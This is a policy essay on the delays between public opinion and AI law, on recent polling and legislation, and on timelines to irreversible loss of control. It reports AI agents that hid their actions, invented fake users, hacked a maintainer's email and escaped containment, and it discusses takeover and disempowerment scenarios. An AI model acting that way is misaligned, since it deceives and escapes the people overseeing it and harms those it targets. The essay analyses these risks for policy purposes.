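After a rule is finished, companies still have to change what they do. The agency needs inspectors who can recognise a violation, and a company may appeal against a penalty. Comparable averages for this stage are hard to find, partly because there is no enforcement date to record when a firm complies early.

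### What makes government faster

Legal deadlines seem to shorten the delay. Statutes or court orders set a timetable for nine of OSHA's 58 standards, and those nine still took an average of 55 months. The average for all 58 was 93 months, which implies an average of about 100 for the other 49. The deadlines may not explain the whole difference, because Congress and the courts may choose the most urgent cases, and Congress also exempted OSHA from some of the usual procedures for at least three of the nine.

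Agencies can sometimes skip the public proposal if they have "good cause", such as an emergency. In a 2026 report, GAO found that 128 of the 1,177 major rules issued between January 2013 and January 2025 had no prior proposal. Of those 128, 55 were responses to COVID-19. Congress can also waive the requirement, as it did for the rules on pandemic loans to small businesses.

An emergency power may be of little use if the legal test for using it is too strict. OSHA can issue temporary standards for urgent hazards, but GAO reported in 2012 that OSHA had not done so since 1983 because the necessary evidence was hard to assemble. OSHA next used the power in 2021, in response to COVID-19. A similar test could be even harder to meet for a loss of control over AI, because a regulator would have to show that it was likely before it had ever happened.

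Regulators can skip some of these steps by using powers they already have. The law that created OSHA requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards. In 2009 OSHA used that duty against a large retailer after a holiday crowd crushed a worker to death. It didn't have to write a rule about crowds first. An agency with a broad duty to prevent dangerous products might be able to act against an AI company in the same way, although the company could argue in court that the duty didn't cover AI.

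Ready-made text also saves time. When Congress created OSHA, it told the agency to adopt existing industry and federal standards within two years, without the usual procedures. Most of those standards have hardly changed since, despite decades of new machinery. An AI bill drafted in advance could likewise let legislators act as soon as the issue reached the agenda, but by then it might describe systems that companies no longer build.

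An executive order can take effect the day a president signs it, but it can use only powers the president already has, and the next president can revoke it.

Elections can hurry officials who want to act before voters replace them. Agencies also typically issue more rules during the transition from one president to the next, GAO found, and the new administration may then issue fewer. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *GAO database on rules and major rules* shows 79 major rules in 2025, down from 168 in 2024. Part of that drop probably reflects the rush before President Biden left office, but it also means that putting a law into effect can slow at the rulemaking stage when the presidency changes hands.

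A sudden disaster can put an issue on the agenda within days, but about four years after a sugar-dust explosion killed 14 workers in Georgia, OSHA still had no standard to prevent such explosions. In about half the American states, voters can pass a law through a ballot initiative, which bypasses the legislature but not the courts or the agency that must enforce it.

### Adding up the stages for one law

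In a hypothetical case, a majority already wants a federal statute that requires a licence to train the largest AI models, and every stage of the process goes well.

| Stage | Time | What can happen at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators take up the issue | 6 months | Supporters draft the bill |
| The bill passes and takes effect | 6 months | An agency studies the problem and plans the rules |
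| The agency writes the rules | 18 months | It hires and trains inspectors |
| The rules take effect | 2 months | Companies prepare their applications |
| Enforcement first changes what a company does | 6 months | The agency processes other applications |
| **Total, one after another** | **38 months** | |

Passing the bill, writing the rules and enforcing them take an estimated 30 months in total. None of these three estimates is pessimistic. The bill passes about as quickly as the Affordable Care Act did after its introduction, and the agency writes its rules in less than half the four-year average for GAO's 16 cases. If the rules took four years, the total would be 68 months.

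Doing some of the work in parallel would shorten the delay. If the agency's early planning took six months off the rulemaking, and hiring inspectors in advance took four months off enforcement, the total would fall from 38 months to 28. But some steps have to wait for others. The agency can't issue binding licence rules before Congress gives it the authority, and inspectors can't enforce a rule before it takes effect.

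Congress could save more time by putting the main prohibition in the statute itself and making it take effect on the day the law is signed. Removing the 20 months for writing the rules and bringing them into force would cut the original total to 18 months. Legislators would then have to define the largest models themselves, and a company that disputed the definition could go to court. If a judge suspended the law for two years during the case, that delay would be longer than the 20 months saved.

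## Public opinion and law on AI since 2021

Congress has not passed a licence law of that kind, or any other statute that limits how companies develop the most powerful AI models. American opinion turned against AI between December 2022 and August 2023. About two years later, California enacted SB 53, the first state statute on the safety of those models. It requires companies to publish information about their safety practices but not to slow development.

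### When opinion shifted

Since 2021, the American polling organisation Pew Research Center has asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. The figures below come from Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). The last column is the share who are more concerned minus the share who are more excited.

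| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | +19 |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | +23 |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | +42 |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | +40 |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | +40 |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | +43 |

Almost all of the change came between the second and third surveys. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and Tech Brew (2025) links the rise in concern to the attention ChatGPT brought to AI. Concern then hardly moved for three years, although AI systems improved greatly. Page and Shapiro's record of earlier issues suggests that policy often follows a lasting shift of 14 points, though less reliably than a shift of 20 points or more.

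In another series, opinion turned at a different date. Gallup and Bentley University found that attitudes to AI improved for two years and then worsened in 2026. Semafor reports that nearly four in ten adults now believe AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier. The questions in the two series measure different things, since a person can be uneasy about the spread of AI and still think it has done more good than harm so far.

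Question wording also affects how large the majority looks. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in each. But many people choose a middle answer when offered one, as 37 percent did in Pew's latest survey.

Opinion on AI in the United States is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults felt positive about AI than negative, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). A delay between opinion and policy measured from American polls therefore applies only to American law.

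### What the questions measure

Pew's question about concern is absolute because it doesn't refer to current law. It could serve as a proxy for the preferred level of policy, P\*, as dislike of the Soviet Union did for defence. The proxy would be rough, because someone who worries about AI in daily life may be thinking of faked videos or lost jobs rather than loss of control over AI.

Pew has also asked whether people worry more that government will go too far in regulating AI or that it won't go far enough. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* reports that in 2024, 58 percent chose "not far enough" and 21 percent "too far". The question comes close to measuring a relative preference, but it is about the future, so each answer combines what a person wants with what they expect. Someone who wants a mild law and expects Congress to do nothing gives the same answer as someone who wants a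 ban.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a direct measure of relative preference, with 65 percent of respondents saying government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Even if everyone else had said "too much", net support for more regulation would be +30, and the true figure is probably higher because some people will have been satisfied or unsure. Many optimists agreed: ScienceBlog reports that 43 percent of those who thought AI would be very good for the country also said government had done too little.

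Several pollsters ask whether AI is developing too fast. This question also measures a relative preference, but for the pace of development instead of the strictness of the law. More people may say "too fast" because companies have sped up, even if nobody has changed their mind about the right speed. A disclosure law that didn't affect the pace would give them no reason to change their answer. This is arguably the more useful measure for anyone worried about loss of control, since their concern is ultimately how fast development goes.

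Polls in 2026 gave similar results. In February, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In May, YouGov (2026) found 71 percent and 2 percent. In late September, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported 64 percent and 8 percent from a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. These figures don't form a trend, because the pollsters offered different answer options. For example, 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure.

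Many Americans also worry about losing control of AI. Roser cites a Quinnipiac University poll from September 2026 in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same about promoting innovation (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Neither question asked people what they would give up in return.

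### How much AI matters to voters

Few Americans voted mainly on AI in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites an October New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue in their vote, compared with 22 percent who named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 3 percent called AI the most important problem facing the country. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that after the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI ranked last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 percent.

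Exit polls seem to contradict this but are compatible with it, because a voter can call many issues major but name only one as the most important. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote (Gage, *The AI Factions*, 2026). *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. Data centres also affect local electricity bills, so a voter who cared about them may have thought little about the AI that companies train in them.

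The single-choice questions are better evidence of how many votes a legislator would lose by ignoring AI, but they can understate the issue's influence on elections. Hashim and colleagues point out that gun safety and abortion have never been among the top five issues for most voters, yet people who vote solely on one of those issues can decide a close election.

Candidates acted as though AI mattered. Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Political groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million, which Gage divides into $27.9 million from groups that favour light regulation and $44.4 million from those that want more safeguards or oppose the industry's power. Two of the latter groups campaigned against 11 candidates, all of whom lost,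 though the results were so lopsided that some would probably have lost anyway.

The advertising may not have worked. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so Democrats had little to distinguish them on the issue.

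Hashim concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI didn't decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Yet the law firm WilmerHale, in its client advice *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda in January 2027. An issue can therefore be urgent for legislators but minor for most voters. Legislators' interest can lead to hearings and bills, but AI companies' opposition may outlast that interest if few voters are paying attention.

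### What governments have done

On 30 October 2023, within three months of the August survey, President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required companies to tell the federal government when they trained the largest models and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

California's legislature passed a much stricter measure, SB 1047, in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, even if companies didn't use them in risky ways. He signed a milder bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto.

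New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models.

The European Union's AI Act covers far more than frontier models. It entered into force in August 2024, but its rules take effect in stages. Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring, applied from February 2025, and duties for companies that make general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The EU has postponed most duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products such as toys, it has postponed them to August 2028.

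| Measure | Enacted | In force | First binding duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | October 2023 | October 2023 | January 2024 (revoked January 2025) |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | August 2024 | February 2025 for banned uses, August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Never | None |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
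| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

Federal policy has also moved against regulation. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* describes it as a challenge to the will of voters in both Democratic and Republican states. Republicans in Congress also planned a statute to override state AI laws, but the midterms upended that plan, according to *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026).

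On 29 September 2026, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals to regulate frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. None had become law by early December 2026, and any bill still pending will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

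Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. Democrats will have large majorities, with 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats by WilmerHale's count. But ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 votes, so they would need five Republicans. They would also need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

### The intervals

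Three starting dates are reasonable: December 2022, when Pew last polled before concern rose; August 2023, when Pew first found a majority more concerned than excited; and August 2024, when it found a majority worried that regulation would not go far enough. The table counts calendar months from each date and leaves out the EU because the polls are American.

| Event | From December 2022 | From August 2023 | From August 2024 |
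|---|---|---|---|
| Biden signs his executive order | 10 | 2 | 10 months earlier |
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | 21 | 13 | 1 |
| Newsom signs SB 53 | 33 | 25 | 13 |
| SB 53 takes effect | 37 | 29 | 17 |
| Hochul signs the RAISE Act | 36 | 28 | 16 |
| Illinois enacts SB 315 | 43 | 35 | 23 |
| Companies sign the White House accord | 45 | 37 | 25 |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 take effect | 49 | 41 | 29 |
| Illinois audits begin, at the earliest | 61 | 53 | 41 |
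| Congress passes a frontier AI law | More than 48 | More than 40 | More than 28 |

August 2023 is the best of the three starting dates for most purposes, because it marks a majority on a question whose wording did not change. The first state law passed 25 months after that date and took effect after 29. Both lags are a year shorter if counted from the majority on regulation, but that majority may well have existed before Pew asked about it. If counted from the shift in the Gallup series, California and New York legislated before opinion turned.

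SB 53 took effect only three months after Newsom signed it. The statute itself sets out the main duties, so companies didn't have to wait years for an agency to write rules. This was easier to do in a law that requires companies to publish documents than it would be in one that restricts which models they may train.

The last row matters most for loss of control, and it has no end date yet. That is typical in Gilens and Page's data. If the chance of adoption stayed constant over time, about 74 percent of proposals with narrow majority support and 63 percent of those with 80 percent support would remain unadopted after 40 months.

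Elections have also changed AI policy for reasons that had little to do with AI. Trump won the 2024 election, when AI affected hardly anyone's vote, and then revoked the only federal reporting requirement for frontier models. The Democrats who won in 2026 mostly favour more regulation, but Reason attributes the scale of their win largely to Trump's general unpopularity. Electing different politicians may therefore bring AI policy closer to what the public wants in 2027, after moving it further away in 2025.

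### Which measures could slow development

A law can require companies to disclose what they are doing, require outsiders to check it, or let someone stop it. So far, Illinois is the only American state that requires outside checks, and no state has a law that lets someone stop what a company is doing.

| Measure | Main requirements | Could it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | No |
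| New York RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits | No |
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors, all voluntary | No |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessments and incident reports for the most powerful models | Yes, on the EU market |
| Federal proposals | A regulator in the Commerce Department, with evaluations | Yes, if enacted |

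Disclosure can still have some effect. SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the RAISE Act requires it within 72 hours. These reports could give legislators evidence for a stricter law. A company might also delay a risky release if it had to describe the risk in public, though neither law requires a delay.

California's SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut their largest models down completely and forbidding them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature also banned deploying such models in the version of the RAISE Act it first passed, but the final version dropped the ban. In both states the governor accepted disclosure requirements but resisted rules that could stop a release, a difference that a simple count of laws would not show.

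The European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the EU market. That could cost the company a lot of money, but it could still train and use the model in the United States. If the danger arises during training or inside the company, a ban on European sales might come too late to help.

The three federal proposals would all let government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a law that slows development, because it would let government require limits on how fast capabilities grow and place its evaluators inside the companies. According to Transformer, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin around September 2028, 61 months after the August 2023 survey.

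The voluntary accord took effect much faster, but a company that ignores it breaks no law. The accord still has a little force, because a company that misled the public about its commitments could face legal trouble. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match their statements to Congress and regulators.

Restrictions on data centres may slow AI more than any of the state safety laws. Mills reports that voters opposed data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November 2026. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped data centres. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations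 ahead* (2026). Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion of American data centre capacity.

These measures came quickly. Reason describes data centres as practically a non-issue as late as 2025, which puts the delay between public opinion and policy at about a year. Ballot measures helped, because local voters could decide without waiting for a legislature. But companies can build in another county or abroad, and they can keep training models in the data centres they already have.

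### Whether AI is a partisan issue

Voters in both parties want similar safeguards, but they disagree more about the pace of AI and the government's record on it. The first two rows below come from an AI Policy Institute poll reported in Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026). The others come from YouGov's June results, AP-NORC, ScienceBlog's account of the Annenberg survey and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

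| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must test models for safety before release | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Nobody should build AI until people can control it | 84% | 83% | 1 |
| AI is advancing too quickly (June 2026) | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| AI is developing too quickly (September 2026) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| AI risks are very serious (September 2026) | 53% | 29% | 24 |

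The gap on "too little" may partly reflect who is in office, since Democrats were judging a government led by a Republican president. The third and fourth rows might show the parties moving apart over the summer of 2026. Leaders of AI companies were then calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and Trump was resisting because of competition with China. Republicans may have followed Trump. But the gaps could also differ because the two pollsters used different samples and answer options.

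Pew's series is better evidence of change, because one organisation asked the same question throughout. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited about AI fell by nine points, according to Pew Research Center (2025). The share of Democrats rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in 2025. The national figure has been flat since 2023 even though the parties moved in opposite directions. Republicans had been more worried in earlier years, so the parties ended up close together.

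Trust in the government to regulate AI has changed in a similar way. In 2025, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, Tech Brew reports. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) confirms that this reverses the parties' earlier positions. People seem to trust regulation more when their own party would be doing it.

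Politicians are further apart on AI regulation than their voters. On a scale from −100 for maximum regulation to +100 for minimum, Penta's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) put the average Democrat in its analysis at −31 and the average Republican at +34. Voters may copy that division if AI gets more coverage, but they hadn't done so on data centres by November 2026. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted on the local measures, and most Republicans told CBS they opposed a data centre in their community.

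Neither party has an established reputation on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. The implied thermostat works only if voters know which party wants more regulation, so AI was probably still closer to a nonpartisan issue for the public at the end of 2026, though it could be becoming partisan.

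### Whether demand has eased

If AI were already a partisan issue, the public as a whole should have wanted more regulation after Trump took office. Pew's concern figure only went from 51 percent in August 2024 to 52 percent in June 2026, but the June survey could easily have missed a normal thermostatic swing. At the yearly rate that Coggins and colleagues found for business regulation, the swing would have been about 0.6 points by June 2026, and Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for that survey. Pew's question is also at best a stand-in for P\*.

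Polls also show no clear sign that demand for regulation fell after states passed laws. SB 53 was already in force when Pew found 63 percent saying AI was advancing too quickly, and a similar share said so in September. YouGov reported that month that concerns were rising quickly. But none of these polls asked the same question about regulation before and after the law.

The thermostatic model wouldn't predict much easing in demand for regulation in any case. SB 53 leaves the pace of development to the companies, and people outside California have little reason to know about it. Federal policy became more permissive over the same period, which should have increased demand. A better test would be to ask Californians and people in similar states, before and after a new law takes effect, whether government has done too little.

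A federal law in 2027 would be a stronger test, because it would probably get heavy coverage and Democrats in Congress would probably claim credit for it. Even a law that only required disclosure might then reduce the share of people saying "too little".

### Whether officials were responding to voters

Some of the most important steps on AI came too early for the shift in opinion to have caused them. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed and before Pew first asked its question. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In July, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and Biden's order later built on them. Both the statement and the commitments came before Pew had found a majority concerned. ChatGPT could have alarmed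 the public, the experts and the White House at about the same time.

Experts and companies also shaped the California law. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and SB 53 drew on their report. Anthropic, a leading AI company, supported the bill. Several large developers were already publishing safety frameworks, so part of the law made existing practice compulsory. In Mills's article, Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, described the message of some industry leaders as "You can regulate us, set rules for us, but don't really."

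The low salience of AI fits this reading, since governors who signed AI laws in 2025 had little reason to fear losing their jobs over it. If voters had been the main influence, the stronger bill should also have had a better chance, since large majorities in both parties say they want mandatory testing before release.

Voters probably had more influence in 2026. Mills reports that Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania became more sceptical of data centres as election day approached. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, took this as a sign of public resistance but admitted that he hadn't seen their internal polling. The White House accord came five weeks before the midterms, when 67 percent of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but also two weeks after company leaders called for a slowdown. The timing therefore fits pressure from voters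 and from industry equally well.

The local ballot measures are the clearest case of voters changing policy, because voters made the decision themselves. But according to Reason, their main worry about data centres was electricity prices. Other objections included water use and environmental damage. A law that slowed the training of AI models would do little about some of these complaints, so voters who blocked a data centre might not push as hard for such a law.

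## How much time there may be before loss of control becomes irreversible

A law that slows AI has to take effect while people can still change the outcome. Forecasts of when people might lose that ability range from within a year to after 2050, and some researchers doubt that it will happen at all. Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different events, and few predict a loss of control directly.

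### The deadline for a law

The deadline is the last date on which a law could take effect and still prevent an irreversible loss of control. It comes before the point of no return because companies need time to comply and regulators need time to catch those that don't.

In a hypothetical case, a company starts training a dangerous model in March 2029. The model copies itself to untraceable computers in September 2029 and starts openly defying people in September 2031. A ban on training such models would have to be working by March 2029 to prevent this. A law that let a regulator shut models down could work until September 2029, if the regulator recognised the danger in time. A legislature that waited for open defiance would act two years too late.

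A national law may also stop being enough before anyone loses control of a system. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, explained why in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). If a company built very powerful AI and then held it back for safety reasons, there is a good chance that the system or the methods behind it would leak or be stolen. A rival country could then continue the work, and American law couldn't stop it. Christiano thinks companies would need months, possibly six to 12, to fix their security, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

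A modest law that slowed AI development by a year would also push back the deadline, giving legislators roughly another year to pass a stronger one.

### Systems that resist correction

The most familiar route to irreversibility is an AI takeover. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition of one from a November 2026 lecture in Toronto. Under this definition, AI systems with their own goals would "call the shots" as people do today, and a president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military.

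Some early signs have already reached the news. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, describes a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When a human maintainer got in its way, the agent hid what it had done, invented a second user to vouch for the request and hacked the maintainer's email. In July, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had broken out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. People found out about both incidents, which are good evidence that AI systems will sometimes try to evade human control but weak evidence that people couldn't stop them.

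Incidents like these could increase public demand for limits. But if AI systems became better at deception, voters would hear of fewer incidents while the danger grew. A year with few reported incidents could mean that companies had made their systems safer or that the systems had learned to hide what they were doing, and voters would have no way to tell which.

A disaster might not come in time to warn voters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median AI expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. If such an event did happen, the experts saw a 25 percent chance of it coming by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2035. Multiplying these figures gives an overall chance of about 16 percent by 2031 and 31 percent by 2035.

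### Dependence on AI

People could also keep the power to switch AI off but find it too disruptive to use. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which AI becomes deeply embedded in society and displaces human workers. In this scenario, successive smaller disruptions weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe.

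Suppose an electricity company has 200 employees who can run the grid without AI, and needs at least 100 of them to do it safely. After AI takes over the routine work, 15 percent of these employees leave each year and the company doesn't replace them. About 104 remain after four years and 89 after five. The company can no longer run the grid safely without AI, but customers haven't noticed because the lights have stayed on. If legislators ordered the company in year six to stop using AI, they would cause blackouts, so they probably wouldn't give the order.

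Voters would see lower prices and better services long before they saw this downside. Job losses would be the most visible warning, and might lead people to demand limits while withdrawal was still practical.

Dependence on AI is seldom strictly irreversible, since the electricity company could train new staff in a few years. It becomes irreversible if people have to stop relying on the AI faster than they can rebuild lost skills, for example because the AI has started to resist correction.

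### Losing leverage over the state

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without a hostile AI or any single breakthrough. Governments pay attention to citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work and most tax revenue came from AI companies, a government would lose less by ignoring the public, even if elections continued as usual.

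In the earlier equation for policy responsiveness, B would shrink towards zero. Net support for stricter AI law might stay at +45 for years while policy stopped responding to it. Voters would notice that they weren't getting what they wanted, but American majorities often don't get what they want, so a permanent loss of influence would look much like ordinary gridlock. Researchers would also struggle to detect it, since estimating B takes decades of budget and polling data.

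Losing this leverage would also make the other two dangers harder to correct, because voters could no longer get laws passed on either. The nearest thing to a forecast of this loss is a Forecasting Research Institute question about democracy. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25 percent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. The question covers only part of what Kulveit and colleagues describe, since a country could keep its elections while its voters lost their influence.

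CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) suggests that gradual disempowerment may be the hardest scenario to stop. However, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A public backlash could interrupt that progress, but only if it came while governments still had reason to listen to voters. Local votes against data centres have begun to interrupt it on a small scale.

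### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

Most published forecasts give dates for AI capabilities. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026 he would have said this was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because AI had begun solving famous problems in mathematics, and he thinks AI research suits it even better because a researcher can test whether a new training method works without a theory of why. Patel also cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI.

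In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that within three years AI will be able to keep accelerating its own development with a fixed supply of computing power. His median date for full automation is 2040. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50 percent and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027.

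The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047. Allowing for the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' chances fall to about 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065.

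The panel may have been too cautious. It answered in April and May 2026, before that autumn's results in mathematics. Its experts expected that by the end of the year, the best model would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours with 80 percent success. METR reported a figure of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most and AI experts had underestimated it less. But 18 months is a short test for a forecast about 2050.

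These dates are for a capability, and loss of control could come before it, after it, or never. People might keep control indefinitely of a system that can do every office job. But a system that excelled at hacking and AI research might escape control decades before the panel agreed that AGI existed, because it was still poor at many ordinary jobs. A system might also escape control inside a company, before it was commercially available or cheap enough to meet the definition.

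The same caution applies to narrower milestones. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, defined as the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Reaching that point would speed up AI development and leave less time to pass a law, but it could happen without a loss of control.

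### Forecasts of loss of control

A few people have estimated the risk of loss of control itself. Christiano told an audience in Toronto that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. Wells reports that Christiano called it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly more than 10 percent if developers took no precautions that slowed them down.

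Christiano also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) would arrive within a year. Assuming a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply at least a 30 percent chance of takeover within the year if superintelligence arrives. He is therefore predicting both very fast progress and a high chance of failing to control the result. Someone who agreed with him about the speed but thought control much easier would estimate a far lower chance of takeover.

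Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR, also warned in November 2026 that he thinks AI has about an even chance of destroying or disempowering humanity by the end of 2030 without a substantial, deliberate slowdown, according to *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026). In the debate with Erdil, Kokotajlo said that people would probably lose control within a couple of years unless AI companies slowed down substantially.

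The institute's forecasts are much lower, but they concern an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population. The institute also put a similar question to four leading AI models, and *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports their median answers.

| Forecaster | Event | Chance | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover within a year | About 10% | Some chance of a slowdown |
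| Christiano | AI takeover within three years | About 50% | Development as fast as possible |
| Jurkovic | Humanity destroyed or disempowered by the end of 2030 | About 50% | No substantial slowdown |
| Kokotajlo | Loss of control within a couple of years | Probable | No substantial slowdown |
| Expert panel | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2030 | 1% | Rapid AI progress |
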